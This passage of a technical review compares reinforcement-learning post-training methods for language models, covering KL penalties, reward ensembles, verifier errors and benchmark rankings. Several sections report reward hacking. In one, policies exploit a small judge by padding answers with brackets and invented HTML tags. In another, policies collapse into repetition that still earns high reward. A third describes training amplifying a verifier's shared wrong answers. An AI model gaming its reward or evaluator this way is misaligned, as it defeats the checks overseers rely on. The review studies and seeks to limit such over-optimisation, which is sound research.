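$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The formula averages over possible values of the reward, such as the scores from different models. The result is close to the mean score when $\beta$ is large and close to the lowest score when $\beta$ is small. Keeping only the first two terms of the formula's series expansion gives the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

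Suppose two reward models agree about A and B but give C scores of 2 and 0. At $\beta = 0.2$, the formula reduces C's reward from 2 to 0.14. The optimal policy then chooses B 98% of the time, so the true reward is 0.98 instead of 0.02. If both models gave C a score of 2, its reward would stay at 2 and the true reward at 0.02. Ono and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that policies still exploit flaws shared by all the models in an ensemble.

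### Reward models, judges and verifiers

Ackermann and colleagues also compared defences across three sources of reward, using Qwen 2.5 models as the policies. The first was a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final win rates. The other two graded answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. One was a rule that checked the answer and its format, and the other was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that was given the right answer and scored correctness from 1 to 5.

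| Reward and test | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, AlpacaFarm win rate | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Model judge, GSM8K accuracy | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule, GSM8K accuracy | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
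| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped when the reward was easy to exploit. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with a model as judge almost never gave a correct answer by the end of training. In the smaller policy's runs, Ackermann and colleagues saw responses fill up with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded even though it had been given the correct answer. With a rule-based reward, the penalty made no clear difference to the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's score by about 8 points. These results are good support for dropping the penalty when a reliable program checks the answers, and for keeping some defence against exploitation when a model checks them.

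The AlpacaFarm figures probably understate the danger from reward models, because those runs stopped early based on the win rate on the training prompts. The judge in this experiment was also very small, and stronger judges gave better results.

Ackermann and colleagues describe a kind of reward hacking with a rule-based reward too. Without regularisation, on the harder MATH problems, accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularisation, both improved. But the reward was correctness, so this looks more like uneven learning than the exploitation of an error in the reward.

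Verifiers make exploitable errors, and published evidence on how much these errors matter is mixed. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, cite Plesner and colleagues, who found that wrong verdicts on up to 20% of answers lowered validation reward by at most a point. They also cite Egashira and colleagues, who found that systematic errors can delay training or make it collapse. Li, Pandey and Chen propose that the outcome depends on whether the verifier makes the same mistake on many prompts.

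The experiment to test this used a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. This set-up was small enough to compute the probability of every two-digit answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, accepted answers keep the same proportions as in the reference model because they have equal reward. Real training departs from this because all problems share the same weights. If the verifier accepts "07" on only one problem, training on the other 63 makes the model less likely to write it on that problem too. This effect is absent if the verifier accepts "07" on all 64.

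Wrong answers initially made up 12.8% of accepted answers. After training without a KL penalty, this share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, and the model was right 97% of the time. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0%, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs, and accuracy was 84%. The difference was much larger under GRPO with groups of eight, where the share ended 10 percentage points below its starting level when each problem had its own wrong answer and 66 points above it when all problems had the same one.

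A KL penalty removed the benefit of each problem having its own wrong answer. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach.

The penalty itself causes some of that lost accuracy. At $\beta = 0.3$, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of an answer by only 28. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, the optimal policy solves it about 60% of the time even with a perfect verifier. The experiment therefore shows that a strong penalty can be harmful, but reward hacking does not explain all of the fall in accuracy.

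It also suggests fixing shared errors before scattered ones. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrong verdicts. Removing the shared error left the model 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. These results come from a tiny model whose training data included examples of the wrong answers, and nobody has yet measured this kind of sharing in a full-sized language model.

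### Clipping and the choice of advantage

Clipping does not change the objective, so it can affect how fast a policy reaches a flaw in the reward but not whether exploiting the flaw increases the objective. The same is true of a baseline that leaves the expected gradient unchanged. GRPO, by contrast, divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small gaps between scores. If those gaps are mostly reward-model error, GRPO should learn more from that error than RLOO or Dr. GRPO does.

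There is little direct evidence for or against any of this. Gao and colleagues remark that PPO's built-in limit on each update slows the growth of the KL divergence, and that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they did not know. They varied the penalty but not the clipping. Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO's centred advantage and made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Their policies still exploited the judge. In Qi and colleagues' chat experiment, both GRPO and DPPO eventually did worse on AlpacaEval as their reward rose, so replacing the ratio test, as DPPO does, did not prevent over-optimisation.

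Li and colleagues' results hint that the way the advantage is computed has an effect, though the size of the updates could explain the whole difference between the two setups they compared. When all problems shared one wrong answer, that answer's share rose by 66 points under sampled GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and by 3 points with exact gradients and a plain mean baseline. Tripling the learning rate in the second setup increased the rise from 3 to 60 points. Dividing by the standard deviation can also make updates larger.

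The biggest reported gain comes from splitting the advantage into parts. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single score lets GRPO improve whichever quality the reward model is most sensitive to, such as length, at the expense of the rest. Its method, GPRL, uses a preference model that compares responses along three learned dimensions. GPRL computes a normalised advantage for each dimension and adds them with weights that depend on the prompt. If the differences between responses concentrate in one dimension, a controller reduces that dimension's weight and raises the KL coefficient.

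Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPRL reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with shorter responses, against 41.9% for GRPO with a conventional reward model of the same size. The preference model alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since SPPO and GPO both scored slightly lower with it than with the conventional reward model. The gain could still come from GPRL's separate advantages, its controller or its changing KL penalty. Over-optimisation would mean that GRPO had done better earlier in the run, which can't be determined from a final score.

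SignCert-PO is cleaner evidence that advantages matter, because it changes only the weights on the advantages and keeps the same reward model and KL coefficient. None of these experiments varies only the clipping range, or compares the gold rewards of PPO, RLOO and GRPO when trained against the same reward model.

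## How the methods are benchmarked

Few papers compare more than two or three of these methods under the same conditions. The larger comparisons often produce conflicting results, partly because they measure success differently.

### Four yardsticks

Final accuracy is the share of benchmark problems that a trained model answers correctly. This simple measure also depends on how the tester collects and marks the answers. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, reports that one 950-million-parameter model scored 52.2% on Math500 with a response limit of 2,500 tokens and 73.4% with a limit of 16,000. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit in which four set-ups of common programs for checking mathematics answers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in equivalent forms. Final accuracy also does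 not show whether the model did better earlier in the run.

A judged win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's response to a fixed opponent's. It suits open-ended chat, but the judge's tastes become part of the score. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, from 2024, describes PPO models that scored highly on a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval and were still "extremely yappy". Random judging errors also shrink the differences between methods. If the true win rate is $w$ and the judge is right with probability $q$, the measured rate is

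$$q\,w + (1-q)(1-w)$$

With $q = 0.7$, true win rates of 60% and 80% become 54% and 62%, and even a perfect model scores only 70%.

Comparing rewards at equal KL distance from the reference policy shows how much each method gains for a given amount of movement. This matters because the same $\beta$ can impose very different constraints in different methods. But a larger distance isn't necessarily more harmful. A policy that opens every answer with a phrase the reference uses 1% of the time has a KL divergence of at least $\ln 100$, or 4.6, even if nothing else changes. The comparison also leaves out compute, and if the reward is a proxy, a higher reward at the same distance may only mean more over-optimisation. None of the comparisons below ranks methods at equal KL distance, so a method that scores higher in them may only have a looser constraint.

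The newest yardstick is a curve fitted to the results of a run as it uses more compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use the formula

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R(C)$ is the average pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Their fits for two batch sizes show why the ceiling and the efficiency need separate numbers. With a batch of 768 responses, $A = 0.610$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$. With a batch of 2,048, the values are 0.645, 1.70 and 10,909. If both runs start at 0.35 (a value chosen for illustration), the curves give:

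| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A benchmark that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong batch size for a long run.

The ceiling is extrapolated, so it depends on the formula used. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, while the formula above predicted 0.645. The pass rate is also a weak test of generalisation, because it is measured on 1,000 problems held out from the training dataset. In their runs with smaller batches, this pass rate kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving.

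### Rankings at four model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Li's OXRL framework runs every algorithm with the same code for loading models, handling data and scoring. All the models trained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's solutions, the offline preference methods used pairs of model-generated responses, and the online methods sampled four responses per prompt and used no KL penalty. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's test problems. SGRPO is Li's name for GRPO with token-level ratios.

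| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

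SimPO was the worst offline method at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. Li concludes that rankings from small models do not predict results at 7 billion.

That advice is sensible, but the evidence for this particular reversal is weak. The scores above use strict matching, which requires the answer in a set format. Flexible matching also accepts answers in other formats:

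| Algorithm | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible matching, SimPO ranks fourth of the five methods at 7 billion parameters, and the gap between best and worst falls from 9.4 points to 4.7. Li also attributes part of the reversal to formatting. At 3 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score by about 7 points but lowered the flexible score by 19, so whether training helped depends on the marking rule. Li's estimate that increasing model size adds about 50 points also depends on the marking rule, because the untrained 3-billion-parameter model already scored 62.9% under flexible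 matching.

SimPO's settings may have hurt its results at the smaller model sizes. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. SimPO's loss compares average log-probabilities per token, so these values set a target difference of $\gamma/\beta = 5$. To reach it, the geometric mean probability of the preferred response's tokens would have to be about 148 times that of the rejected response's. No realistic pair comes close, so the loss gives almost equal weight to every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly. This doesn't explain SimPO's good strict score at 7 billion parameters with the same settings.

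The 7-billion-parameter runs also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, whereas the main runs at smaller sizes updated every weight (full fine-tuning). Li checked whether LoRA caused the reversal by running both versions at 3 billion parameters. The results differed by at most 1.6 points, so LoRA is an unlikely explanation, but the check is incomplete because there is no full fine-tuning run at 7 billion parameters.

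OXRL reports no results for the online methods at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it provides no evidence about how they compare with offline methods at the size where it reports the reversal. At 1.5 billion, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that fresh samples help. At 0.5 billion, SGRPO scored slightly lower than DPO.

The differences also largely disappeared on other tasks. At 1.5 billion parameters, the spread among five of the methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on the harder MATH problems. With 5,000 test problems, a single MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods reliably. Average scores on three general reasoning benchmarks also differed by about half a point. Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. However,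 the runs were short, with most offline methods taking about one GPU-hour or less at this size, so the models may have learned little beyond how to answer GSM8K problems in the expected format.

### Twenty versions of DPO

In a separate experiment at 1.5 billion parameters, Li trained 20 versions of the preference loss, including ordinary DPO, with five random seeds each. DPO averaged 49.8%. Scores ranged from 38.2% for SimPO to 53.9% for ORPO, which combines a preference loss with supervised fine-tuning. Because testing 19 alternatives makes it likely that one will beat DPO by chance, Li divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 19. No alternative was then significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

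This is good evidence against large gains from changing the loss, at least on this task and with each method's default settings, but much weaker evidence against modest gains. DPO's five scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and an alternative that varied as much would have had to lead by about 6 points to pass the test. Li says the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, which is incompatible with that much variation.

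A seeding bug adds to the uncertainty. Changing the random seed normally changes the order of the training examples, so comparing runs with different seeds shows how much a result depends on chance. Li's code did not pass the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, so offline runs with different seeds were usually exact copies and appeared to have no variance. After fixing this, Li repeated the main offline runs at 1.5 billion parameters. DPO's score fell from 51.2% to an average of 49.1%, and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. The spread among DPO, IPO and KTO grew from 1.2 points to 3.2, although Li still estimates the effect of the loss at about 1 point.

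Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size has no useful error bar. Sampling error from the 1,319 test problems could explain the lead by itself. The results for the 20 losses are also partly inconsistent. Li reports that 12 of the 20 ended all five runs with exactly the same training loss, a sign of the bug, but also reports a spread in accuracy for each of the 12.

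### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 235 for OXRL. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They began with GRPO, DAPO's higher clipping limit and no KL penalty, then tested changes one at a time, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid each choice separately in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

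| Choice | Effect when added to the starting recipe | Effect when removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO or CISPO instead of DAPO's loss | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling with DAPO's loss, but lower efficiency than with CISPO |
| Higher numerical precision in the output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference at 8 billion parameters |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation, not the group's | Similar results | Similar ceiling |
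| Leaving out groups with identical rewards | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |

Three repeats of the full recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

The two columns show that changes that raised the ceiling of a weak recipe often did little for a strong one, presumably because several changes address the same problem. Higher precision reduces the mismatch between the generation and training software, and Khatri and colleagues report that this helps most with losses like GRPO's and DAPO's. DAPO's loss is therefore at less of a disadvantage once the precision problem is fixed, though CISPO still had the higher efficiency, with $B = 2.01$ against 1.77. CISPO's advantage over DAPO is thus smaller in a good recipe than in the first test. The second test doesn't show that higher precision is unnecessary, because higher precision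 helped when they trained the larger Llama 4 Scout.

As DAPO's upper clipping limit increased, the ceiling rose and then fell. CISPO gave nearly the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO's results also changed little once its limits had the right order of magnitude, but the range from its original paper worked poorly in these experiments, and some GSPO runs collapsed partway through. A developer who can't tune the limit therefore has a reason to prefer CISPO.

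Khatri and colleagues compared dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing at all, and all three performed similarly. This supports the view that dividing by the group's standard deviation matters little for ordinary mathematics training. These runs were far longer than Hou's 80 steps and allowed responses of up to 14,000 tokens. Varying the number of responses per prompt between 8 and 32 also made little difference when the total number of responses stayed the same.

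None of these experiments included a KL penalty, so they do not test the reference constraint. They also did not include PPO with a critic, RLOO under that name, or DPO.

### Why CISPO succeeded in one benchmark and failed in the other

CISPO was the preferred loss in ScaleRL, but in OXRL it reduced a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 19.6% to 0.2%. Model size is unlikely to explain the drop, since SGRPO improved the same model.

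ScaleRL caps the weight on each token at a value between 4 and 8 and, like MiniMax's M2 models, sets no lower limit, whereas Li kept the weight between 0.8 and 1.2. Li's lower limit could seriously harm training. If a token with a negative advantage has fallen to 1% of its old probability, its gradient has a weight of only 0.01 without a lower limit. With Li's limit the weight is 0.8, so CISPO keeps lowering the token's probability at nearly full strength. PPO's clipping would have set the token's gradient to zero.

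But the limits can't be the full explanation. Li reports that 73–85% of updates hit a limit, and that the measured KL divergence was "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. Ratios start close to 1 when a model trains on fresh responses, so such a high share suggests either a policy that had already broken down or an error in computing the ratios. Li describes this version of CISPO as a sentence-level method with per-token clipping. If the code multiplied the ratios of all the tokens in a response, most results would fall outside 0.8 to 1.2 even in a stable run.

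OXRL's result is therefore evidence about only one implementation. ScaleRL gives a much better indication of how CISPO performs, although only for reasoning tasks and larger models. GSPO's poor scores in OXRL call for similar caution, because its performance in ScaleRL depended strongly on the scale of its clipping limits.

### Equal tuning budgets

A method can score higher on a benchmark simply because it was given more attempts. If a method's score varies by 2.3 points between runs, as DPO's did in OXRL, the best of ten equally good settings will score about 3.5 points higher than a typical one. A paper that tries ten settings for its own method and runs the baseline once will therefore often report a gain even if the two methods are equally good.

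*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by giving every algorithm the same budget. It compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. Each algorithm was run with 27 combinations of settings, made up of three learning rates, three weights on the KL term and three values of one further setting. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering questions from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows some of the win rates against the supervised starting model, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter model.

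| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of several samples | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so two methods must differ by roughly 9 points for the difference to be unlikely to be chance. The top five methods on summaries are too close to rank. PPO scores 11 points below REINFORCE with a baseline on one task and 10 points below it on the other, which supports Ahmadian and colleagues' case for simpler methods.

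However, equal budgets are not always fair to complicated methods. For PPO, the third setting was the sampling temperature. The search did not cover the clipping range, the $\lambda$ that controls how PPO uses its critic, or the critic's learning rate. Simpler methods have fewer such settings to get wrong. Many algorithms also did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, so a lower one might have changed the ranking.

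The DPO result applies only to online DPO, because Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during training. They list $\beta = 0$ as its best setting on summaries. In the standard loss, that value would make every gradient zero, so their implementation must use the parameter differently.

The judge was right about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, no method could have scored above 70%, but GRPO scored 75%. Either these pairs were easier to judge than the ones used to measure the judge's accuracy, or the GRPO-trained model had learnt to write what the judge overrates. Spangher and colleagues warn that some policies received high rewards after collapsing into repetition, and one of their sample outputs consists only of the fragment "increa" repeated.

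### Seeds and small benchmarks

Lian's December 2025 comparison shows that the differences between methods can be small. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the Countdown puzzle and tested it on four other benchmarks. The DAPO version shown here leaves out dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose responses all receive the same reward.

| Benchmark | No further training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO |
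|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

The results have no error bars. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. PPO and GRPO are therefore tied, and DAPO's lead is uncertain. DAPO also changes GRPO's clipping limit, averages over tokens and drops the KL penalty, so it's unclear from this comparison which change helped.

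Lian's experiments with individual settings are more informative. GRPO did best with $\beta$ at 0.0075 or 0.01 and clearly worse at 0.04. Groups of four worked better than groups of two, but increasing them to eight helped only a little. Dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step and did not improve accuracy. These results come from a single small model, so they are weak evidence for general rules.

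A bigger problem is that this table and OXRL's give different baselines for the same model. Both papers tested it on GSM8K before any further training and used the same evaluation library, but Lian measured 48.4% and Li measured 31.2%. This 17-point gap comes entirely from how they ran and marked the test, and it is almost twice SGRPO's lead over DPO. Comparing a score from one paper with a baseline from another is therefore unreliable.

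Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured several sources of this variation. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. Scores on the smallest benchmarks had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, with settings tuned separately for each model.

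They then retested published models under a common procedure. Other teams had applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation, and most of the resulting models showed little or no reliable improvement. DeepScaleR was the clearest exception, rising from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning did help models that had not already been trained to reason using another model's answers. On Math500, for example, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%.

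Their claim that the gains on the distilled model fall within its normal variation is too harsh. They show the variation between single runs, but the scores are averages of ten runs. The distilled model's standard deviation of 4.8 points on AIME 2024 implies a standard error of 1.5 points for its average. By that measure, FastCuRL's rise from 28.7% to 36.3% is also well beyond the noise from generating answers.

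Ten evaluations can establish that one trained model is better than another, but if each method was used to train only one model, the better one may have come from a lucky training run. OXRL's main contribution is repeating some of the training, and its seeding bug shows how easily such repeats can fail unnoticed.

### Reliance on Qwen models

OXRL and Lian's comparison used Qwen models, and every reinforcement-learning model that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested was built on one. The DeepSeek-R1 distillations they used are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's answers. This matters because some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the reward contains no useful information.

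Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards reflected correct answers. Random rewards did not help the Llama and OLMo models they tested.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to a bias in clipping. Random rewards should otherwise cancel out, because responses of every kind receive positive and negative advantages equally often. If the clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2, a token with an old probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because its ratio cannot exceed 1.11. It can fall below the lower limit, where clipping removes the updates that would push it down further but keeps those that push it back up. The average push is therefore upwards. A token with a probability of 0.05 can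 cross either limit, so it gets no such consistent upward push. Over many updates, clipping strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

One such habit in this model was writing code to solve problems, which correlated with correct answers. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90% under uninformative rewards.

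Contamination may also play a part. According to Qwen's technical report, as cited in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the similarity between MATH's training and validation problems may have caused contamination. If the model has partly memorised the answers, making it more confident could raise its score without improving its reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, which fits this explanation.

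More recent work suggests that the effect extends beyond Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo 2 model prompted with strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper concludes that the outcome depends on the starting model and the information in the prompt, even when the reward carries no information.

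In a comparison of algorithms, a method could score higher than its rivals because it reinforces the model's existing behaviours faster, and clipping rules differ in how quickly they do this. A run with random rewards would show how much of a gain comes from this effect, and repeating the comparison on another model family would show whether the ranking holds. ScaleRL used Llama 4 Scout, and Spangher and colleagues used Gemma, so their results are a useful check on the Qwen-based ones, but neither study included a random-reward control.

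### Recipes for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models often publish their training recipes. Khatri and colleagues re-ran versions of several recipes on their own 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the settings they used, which sometimes differ from those in the original recipes.

| Recipe | KL penalty | Update limit | Advantage | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (GRPO) | None | Ratio clipped at 0.8 and 1.2 | Group mean and standard deviation | Averages the loss within each response |
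| DAPO | None | Ratio clipped at 0.8 and 1.26 | Group mean and standard deviation | Leaves out groups with identical rewards |
| Magistral, from Mistral | None | Separate lower and upper limits, as in DAPO | Group mean, with the batch's standard deviation | Updates the generator continuously |
| MiniMax-M1 | None | CISPO's capped weights | Group mean and standard deviation | Higher precision in the output layer |
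| ScaleRL | None | CISPO's capped weights | Group mean, with the batch's standard deviation | Combines the last three features above |

ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, at 0.61. The GRPO version became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many responses hit the length limit. The recipes differ in several ways besides the update limit, so ScaleRL's lead can't be credited to that limit alone.

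None of the compared methods uses a KL penalty, partly because Khatri and colleagues chose to leave it out. DeepSeek's GRPO originally had one, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps a corrected version but reports that it may be unnecessary for mathematics.

Recipes also differ in ways unrelated to the objective. For example, Kimi k1.5 and DAPO penalise overlong responses, while Qwen3 and GLM-4.1V interrupt the model's reasoning and make it answer. Khatri and colleagues found no benefit from replacing interruptions with a penalty in ScaleRL, but developers have published no comparison for most such choices.

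A model's success therefore does not isolate the effect of any single part of its recipe. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax have different base models, data and amounts of compute, and each team released the version that worked, without also training the same model under a rival's settings. Their models do show that a method can work at a large scale, which small benchmarks cannot show. When several teams independently drop or keep a component, that is a reason to test it, but teams also copy one another's published code, so their agreement may reflect a shared starting point.
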